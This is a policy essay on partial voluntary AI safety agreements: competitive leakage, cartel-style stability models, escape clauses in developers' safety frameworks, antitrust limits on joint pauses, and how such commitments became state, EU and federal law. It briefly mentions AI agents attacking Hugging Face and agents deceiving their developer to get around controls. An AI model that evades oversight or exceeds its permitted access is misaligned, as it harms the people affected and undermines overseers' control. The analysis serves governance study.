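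The complaints about guardrails are the closest thing to direct evidence of leakage in 2026, because those customers objected to the restrictions themselves. Nobody has published how many of them left for that reason. Those who switched to OpenAI chose a developer that had joined the same agreements as Anthropic.

OpenAI may have lost little business from its largest customers by restricting Astra's cyber features. JPMorgan Chase gets OpenAI's cyber models through the Daybreak programme, Mint reports, and has early access to Anthropic's through Project Glasswing. Small security firms without such access have more reason to look for another supplier, but Ramp's shares cannot show whether any did so.

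### Investors

OpenAI had trouble raising money that autumn. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports complaints about the price, the company's losses and its handling of the process. Shares across the industry were also falling, so the trouble may not show that investors punish restraint, although the timing fits.

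Anthropic raised a record $81 billion by going public, according to Landymore. It had been the first to promise embedded evaluators, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without them. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI called OpenAI the biggest loser from the sale. If the sale did shift capital, the money went to a developer that advertises its caution.

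Anthropic's valuation does not show that investors reward caution. It fell from about $2 trillion in mid-August to $1.5 trillion by late October, which Yeni Şafak links to slower growth and cheaper competing models. Investors were also buying a company that, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, will not limit the pace of frontier development alone.

### Who prefers a careful developer

Some customers, insurers, governments and recruits may favour developers that take precautions. This would reduce leakage, and could make it negative if members gained more business from their reputation than they lost through delay.

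A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to want one that stays within its instructions. JPMorgan's arrangements are consistent with that, though it might have chosen the same two suppliers for their capability alone.

Insurers could charge careful developers less, or refuse to cover the others. This works best for ordinary losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophe. If a developer cannot buy cover for its worst accidents, insurers cannot offer it a discount for preventing them.

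Government buyers can favour either developers that accept limits or those that don't. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is fighting this in court. According to the filing, Nolan writes, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Anthropic set these restrictions itself and they did not concern pacing, but the case shows that a large buyer may punish a developer for setting limits.

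The evidence on staff comes mostly from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

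Amodei runs a company that competes for these recruits and was selling shares to the public that autumn, so he stands to gain if people believe his account. Alberto, who blogs about AI, mentions that some readers saw Amodei's first essay on pacing as marketing ahead of the share sale, though he thinks Amodei is mostly honest. The claim about recruits is plausible, since researchers are scarce and companies want to know why they lose them. But confirming it would require the rivals' own records, and it doesn't cover researchers who left a developer because it slowed down.

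Amodei concedes that a careful company attracts recruits more strongly when it is in the lead. If pacing slowed a member enough to lose its lead, the member would also lose some of its appeal to recruits, just when an outsider could offer them work on the most advanced models.

### Speed and paperwork

How much members can lose to outsiders under an agreement depends mostly on whether it slows the members' products. The Accord's controls, auditors and board committees cost little compared with the hundreds of billions that members spend on computing. Customers have little reason to leave a supplier because it hired an auditor, and these safeguards don't free up chips for outsiders. This puts q close to zero in the formula for safeguards, so even a small improvement in safety is a net gain.

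Testing before release could drive customers to outsiders if it takes long enough. Few customers are likely to do a month of engineering work to switch because of a two-week test, but more might if testing held up every model for half a year. Controls that seem to involve only paperwork can also cause delays if an auditor finds a fault and the company delays a release to repair it.

Members of a pacing agreement stand to lose by far the most business to outsiders, because the agreement requires them to do less of what their customers and investors pay for. Covering more developers reduces this loss, since fewer outsiders remain to take the business and some of the customers and investors who leave one member go to another.

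## How outsiders weaken the members' own promises

A member that is losing business to outsiders can leave the agreement or stay and promise less. Either way, competition from careless outsiders makes the member less careful than it had promised to be.

### When an agreement holds together

The usual test of whether an agreement will last comes from the study of cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors modelled firms that jointly keep a price high by selling less. Firms outside the cartel get the high price without limiting their sales, so each member is tempted to leave. The cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A country outside a treaty similarly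 gets cleaner air without paying for it.

Suppose seven developers are in identical positions. Each can take a precaution that uses 10 units of its resources and is worth 3 units to every developer, itself included, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. No developer takes the precaution alone, since it would give up 10 units to gain 3. The members of an agreement decide together, and they take the precaution only if each member comes out ahead. If k members take it, each member gains 3k − 10 and each outsider gains 3k.

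| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Would a member gain by leaving? | Would an outsider gain by joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they take no precaution) | 0 | No | Yes, 2 instead of 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | No, 0 instead of 2 | No, 5 instead of 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Yes, 12 instead of 5 | No, 8 instead of 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | Yes, 15 instead of 8 | No, 11 instead of 18 |
| 7 | 11 | – | Yes, 18 instead of 11 | – |

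An agreement whose members take any precautions is stable only if it has four members. Groups of up to two are also stable, but only because they do nothing and one more member would not change that. With four members, the seven developers together gain 44, compared with 77 if all of them joined and 0 with no agreement. Only the four members would prefer the seven-member agreement.

The four members stay in the agreement because each knows that the other three would stop if it left. If the other three had promised to continue regardless, a member that left would get 9 instead of 2. An unconditional promise can therefore make an agreement less stable.

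Barrett's discouraging main result is that agreements tend to be smaller when they are worth more. If each precaution were worth 6 to every developer instead of 3, two members would be enough to make taking precautions worthwhile for them, and the stable group would shrink to two. Each member would then gain 2, although each developer would gain 32 if all seven joined. If each precaution were worth only 1.5, all seven would join, for a gain of 0.5 each.

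These calculations include only the developers' own gains. Precautions against a catastrophe also protect everyone else, so an agreement that barely benefits its members could still be very valuable to the public.

### When the outsider is also a competitor

In Barrett's setting, a country that benefits from cleaner air without joining the treaty doesn't make the members worse off. But AI developers compete with each other, so an outsider's gain can hurt members. Suppose each outsider in the example also takes 1 from every member by winning away sales and staff. With four members and three outsiders, each member ends up with −1 and each outsider with 16, so the members would have done better with no agreement.

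Four developers who foresaw this would not form an agreement. The smallest group that would benefit has five members, who would gain 3 each. It would be stable because the other four would give up the agreement if one left. Competition therefore raises the number of members an agreement needs. This is good if the extra member can be persuaded to join, but if three of the seven developers would never join, only four remain and no agreement forms. If each outsider took 9 from every member, a single holdout would prevent any agreement, because the other six would lose 1 each by going ahead.

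Developers learn how much they lose by joining an agreement only after they have signed it. Leaving would then be embarrassing, so they are more likely to soften a promise than to withdraw it. The Seoul commitments make softening easy, because each company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it.

### Escape clauses in safety frameworks

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did, though it kept the right to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following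 them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the seven-developer example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of what rivals might do.

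An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises about its "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
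| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers the usual situation in a partial agreement, where there is a close competitor that is careless or whose practices nobody outside can see. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor is using at similar or lower cost, but it has not committed to delaying for it. Its basic protections, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, do not depend on what competitors do.

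The appendix does not define a "significant lead" in months. In the follower model, a leader with a raw lead of six months could stop for twelve months before a follower caught up. If Anthropic judged its lead by the raw figure of six months, it might end a pause well before it had to.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change besides competition. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. A strict promise can in this way distort the measurements that are supposed to trigger it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

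OpenAI kept its safeguard requirements but added an exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a rival develops or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

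Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival raises that baseline, and the three conditions OpenAI attaches to its explicit exception do not apply to this decision.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. This warning is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and lacks its three conditions.

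OpenAI may soon change or drop its exception. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version, so the exception was apparently still in force then. The changes announced with the rewrite made OpenAI's precautions stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Rivals without such monitoring avoid that overhead, but OpenAI accepted it after its own accident without waiting for them to do the same.

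### Whether the clauses make promises stronger or weaker

Companies have a reasonable case for these clauses. Few people believe that a company will let careless rivals overtake it indefinitely, so a promise to do so may be worth little. A narrower promise is easier to believe, and the company can say in advance when it will stop applying. The clauses also give competitors a reason to take care. In the seven-developer example, each member stays because the others would stop taking precautions if it left. An outsider that benefits from those precautions might also behave better if it knew the members could drop them.

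The argument about pointless sacrifice is strong for misuse but weak for accidents. A member that drops an expensive filter adds fairly little danger once an equally capable unfiltered model is on sale. But a member that loosens the controls on its own agents adds to the total hazard, however reckless its rivals are. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out most such loosening if the company applies it honestly.

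But each company applies such a test only to itself. If five members each add 0.01 to the year's cumulative hazard, each might call its own contribution insignificant, although together they add nearly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival also does little to limit risk. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with only slightly stronger ones. Other members with the same clause could do the same, and the least careful developer would then effectively set the standard for all of them. None of the conditions requires OpenAI to restore a safeguard if the rival later improves.

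The two companies' clauses also treat missing information about rivals differently. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it can relax its safeguards, so it must keep them if it doesn't know what a rival is doing. Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. Since developers are secretive about unreleased models, OpenAI's arrangement is safer on this point, although it covers safeguards and Anthropic's covers delays.

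Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if *all* competitors with highly capable models are careful, so one reckless outsider would release Anthropic from it. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could wait for evidence that the others were being careful, and none would have to go first. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence only about the companies that admit them.

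### A few strict members or many lax ones

If a strict promise drives developers away or tempts them to cheat, an agreement could ask for less and cover more of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) gives the classic warning about this: countries mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that countries generally keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. It defines a treaty's *depth* as how much the treaty changes its members' behaviour. A deeper treaty gives members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

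Suppose each of the seven developers can take a lighter precaution that brings every developer a benefit of 1 and places a burden of only 0.5 on the one taking it. Each would take it even if no other developer did, because its own benefit exceeds the burden. An agreement requiring the precaution would therefore achieve nothing, even though all seven would sign it and comply fully. The White House Accord is broad and fairly weak in this sense, because its members had already taken or promised some of its steps.

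Downs and his co-authors suggest that a group can sometimes do better by leaving out countries that would often break the rules. The members can then agree on and enforce stricter rules, which may more than make up for the countries left out.

Whether this works for AI depends on how much of the danger comes from the developers left out. In the earlier case of five equally dangerous developers, a strict agreement under which three halve their accident hazard removes 30 per cent of the total, while a broader one under which all five cut theirs by a tenth removes 10 per cent. But if each of the two outsiders is six times as dangerous as a member, the strict agreement also removes only 10 per cent.

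For biological misuse, a decent filter at every developer with a sufficiently capable model is usually better than an excellent filter at only some of them. An agreement on the pace of AI development has to include the leading developer, however strict its other members are.

A company in a broad agreement can also join a stricter one with fewer members. This seems better than waiting for everyone in the broad agreement to accept stricter terms, since the least willing member can hold up every improvement. But the developers in the stricter group would still have to compete with those outside it.

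### Triggers and matching pledges

An agreement can also be written to take effect only once enough developers have joined. If the seven developers agreed that none would take the precaution until all had signed, each would get 11 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all would sign. Bova and colleagues' proposed promise to give away enormous profits works this way.

The threat to abandon the agreement may not be believable. If six developers signed and the seventh refused, the six would still gain 8 each by going ahead. The seventh knows this, so it can refuse, wait for them to go ahead and collect 18. Competition makes the threat more believable. If the outsider took 9 from every member, the six would prefer to abandon the agreement, and the seventh would have to choose between joining and getting nothing. A trigger also has to end the members' obligations if someone leaves. Otherwise, a developer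 could sign to start the agreement and then withdraw.

The condition for an agreement to take effect can depend on which parties join as well as how many. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once its members held a set share of frontier computing power. This would prevent it from starting with many small companies and no leading developer, but it would give the last large company needed to reach that share the same bargaining power that Russia had.

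A matching pledge is simpler, because a company makes it alone and waits for others to take it up. Anthropic's research institute wrote in June 2026 that the company expected it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Under these conditions, the pledge requires almost nothing of Anthropic until others respond, but rivals learn from it that they would not be pausing alone.

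OpenAI made an unusual conditional pledge much earlier in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would remove a competitor when the leader most needs time. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met the description, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars would have strong reasons to decide that the rival did not.

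### What competition law allows

A pacing agreement has the same form as the cartels that d'Aspremont and his co-authors studied, because its members agree to produce less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are the standard example, and that a court could see a joint pause as one.

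Even if a court considered the benefits of a pause, it might give little weight to safety. An association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, which federal officials cannot block.

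A joint pause carries more legal risk the more firmly it binds the companies. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal agreement but still restrains output. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. The commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A trigger that ends everyone's obligations when one member leaves would also be evidence of one.

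Competition law may discourage even the sharing of safety information, the kind of cooperation that suffers least when a developer stays out. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, as telling legislators that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation by Chinese developers but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The federal competition authorities had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000.

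It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from legal concerns. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' statements and off-the-record remarks by their employees, and a company that does not want to cooperate can use legal risk as an excuse. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors helped develop the legislation they recommend, so they have an interest in presenting the law as the main obstacle.

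That legislation, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, reached Congress on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or jointly delay the development or release of AI to address listed dangers. These include biological and cyber weapons, theft by hostile countries and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers.

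That would cover many of the reasons for pacing. But the word "only" could cause trouble, because a joint slowdown would also save its members money and spare them some competition, and a plaintiff would surely point this out. Some such safeguard is still necessary. Felstead supports only a narrow exception for safety, because a few large companies that agree to release fewer products could simply be protecting their profits.

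He considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. It would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. It could also bind outsiders within the country's jurisdiction, so members would have fewer careless competitors to cite as a reason for relaxing their own promises.

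## How voluntary commitments become law

Legislation can also grow out of companies' own promises. Supporters of partial agreements describe how this could happen. A few companies promise to take precautions and write policies for doing so. By carrying out those policies, they work out what the main terms mean and roughly what compliance costs. Legislators then require the same of every company, including those that promised nothing. If this usually happens, an agreement that does little by itself could still be worth having.

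Amodei made part of this argument in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He asked for a national transparency law instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of disclosing how they tested their models, but that companies might lose the incentive to disclose as the models became more powerful. A law passed before then would require them to continue. Eight months later, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, which showed that such promises can change.

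### What California kept and what it left out

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, is the best example of voluntary commitments becoming law, because its drafters recorded where the idea came from. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that a law was needed because some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that the bill's main requirement was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made", according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

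These statements are much better evidence of influence than similar wording would be. But the co-sponsors wanted votes, so they had good reason to make the bill sound undemanding.

The table compares SB 53 with the Seoul commitments and with the European rules.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one, comply with it and review it every year | Write one and give it to the AI Office |
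| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and describes how | Each company sets its own and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Holding back a model | Required if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Not required, unless the company's framework includes it | Code signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
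| Outside assessment | Explain how outside experts take part | Describe any use of third parties | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

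California made the safety framework from the Seoul commitments a legal requirement, so a company that violates its own framework now breaks the law. The legislature also added duties that the commitments lacked. Large developers must report incidents and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

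The most important omission from SB 53 is the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, which the UK government worded as a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer can release the model whatever the review finds. If a company includes a promise to hold back dangerous models in its framework, the state can enforce it. However, the company can remove the promise as long as it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

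A company can keep its voluntary policy separate from the one the law enforces. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the regulator and another that they intend to follow. The reason may be more innocent, since a lawyer would advise any company to put as little as possible into a document it can be penalized for violating. Either way, a promise in the voluntary policy becomes enforceable only if the company repeats it in the legal document.

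SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did little damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Enforcement of SB 53 is also weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

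An earlier draft of the bill would have partly met that objection. In the summer of 2025, the bill required annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly analysis. The drafters planned to give the young auditing industry time to grow first. The enacted law does not require these audits. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, according to a later Assembly analysis.

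Senator Scott Wiener introduced a much stronger bill in California, SB 1047, in February 2024, before the Seoul commitments existed. It would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it that September and appointed a group of experts, whose report recommended more transparency. Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53.

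The idea of regulating frontier developers did not come from their voluntary commitments. Those commitments may have made a law easier to pass, because nobody could say that publishing a framework was impossible when the largest companies already did it. They may also have limited what legislators asked for, by making existing practice look like the reasonable standard. The SB 53 record supports both readings. The expert report had at least as much influence as the companies, since the co-sponsors based most of their case on it and mentioned the commitments in support.

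### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU wrote its AI Act before the Seoul commitments were published. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and member states gave it final approval on 21 May, the same day the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These requirements cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, though some companies had published their own frameworks before legislators settled the text.

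Company practice probably had more influence on the code of practice, which fills in the details of those duties. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, after several companies had published frameworks, and developers were among the hundreds of participants who commented. The code calls for a framework with thresholds and matching safeguards, much like the companies' own. The experts may have borrowed this design from the companies, but they could also have reached it from ordinary risk management. At most, the voluntary frameworks gave European officials a working model for applying a law they had already passed.

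The code also kept the promise that California dropped, so rules that draw on voluntary practice need not end up with disclosure alone.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, ended up much closer to California's SB 53 than it began. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and adopted much of California's approach, and she said the law built on California's. New York's law also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, allows a $3 million penalty for repeat violations, and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

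Illinois went further on verification. Its SB 315 (2026) requires annual independent audits, which California had considered and left out.

After California acted, other legislatures had a statute to copy and no longer needed to look at the companies' promises. The same has happened in Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the frontier rules in a House draft of June 2026 draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clearest sign is that the draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

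### Whom the laws reach

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they signed an agreement, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would escape that duty. The RAISE Act and SB 315 also target large frontier developers, so the three state laws mostly bind American companies that had already made voluntary commitments, and mainly stop them from abandoning those commitments. The AI Act reaches further because its stricter duties generally begin at 10^25 operations and cover any developer that offers such a model in the EU. That includes Meta, which refused to sign the code, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which stayed out of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies either, but California would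 struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. No state or European law can do much about a model that is trained outside its jurisdiction and never offered within it, and none of these laws limits how fast the frontier advances.

### The contest over a federal law

In the White House Accord, the six members accepted that their four layers of control "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", as quoted by the commentary blog AI Central. Some members had already asked for more. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 and, according to AI Central, had also reversed its opposition to California's safety bills.

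OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said the blueprint reads like a list of duties, but some of the most important duties depend on earlier steps OpenAI did not spell out. Voluntary practice may be most useful for taking those steps. For example, a law cannot require audits until competent auditors exist, and auditors need companies willing to let them practise.

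The hardest dispute is over *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Both would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

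In the House draft of June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have to follow published frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day they failed to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft is stricter than SB 53 on audits and penalties, but labour unions and consumer groups rejected it because of the freeze. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

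Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told a conference he hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might vote on a combined bill in December. Representative Sam Liccardo told the same conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and that these measures could move quickly. Some companies had already done each of these voluntarily, so his remark fits well with the claim that voluntary commitments become law.

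The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose their use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audit. This redraft is the main movement on a frontier safety bill since October. The new Democratic majorities, 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate on the early count, are too small to override a veto on their own, so any bill would need Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

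On 30 November, Amodei published his own outline, an essay that sets out five principles for legislation. In June he had already said that transparency laws were not enough and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The table draws on summaries of the five principles in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), and adds the closest existing rule or promise for each.

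| Principle | What the law would require | Closest existing rule or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments of internal training and use as well as release | SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government bodies or licensed outside firms | Independent evaluation under the EU code; annual audits in Illinois |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access like an employee's | Voluntary promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
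| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to make later ones more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety work | Anthropic's planned voluntary wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to stop training or use if capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | The Seoul promise to hold back models |

The pacing principle would bring back the Seoul promise that California left out, but the authorities would decide when a company had to stop, instead of the company itself. Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single company that abandons its voluntary promises can put the public at risk. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

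Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

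### Do members write rules that suit themselves?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking rules that are too expensive for competitors and, with better evidence, of seeking rules too weak to restrain anyone.

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a start-up with ten employees could not cope with complex rules, and that restrictions on freely downloadable models would drive customers to companies like Anthropic. AI Central argues similarly that because the Accord's members already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, a law based on the Accord would require little of them, while mid-sized competitors would have to build all of this from nothing.

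The laws passed so far do not fit Miller's example. A start-up with ten employees has no obligations under SB 53 unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which the bill's supporters say costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The charge is more plausible for a company just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1 per cent of a company's revenue at $500 million, but less than 0.01 per cent at $60 billion. A power to block releases would also hurt developers of downloadable models more than others, but there is a safety reason for this, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

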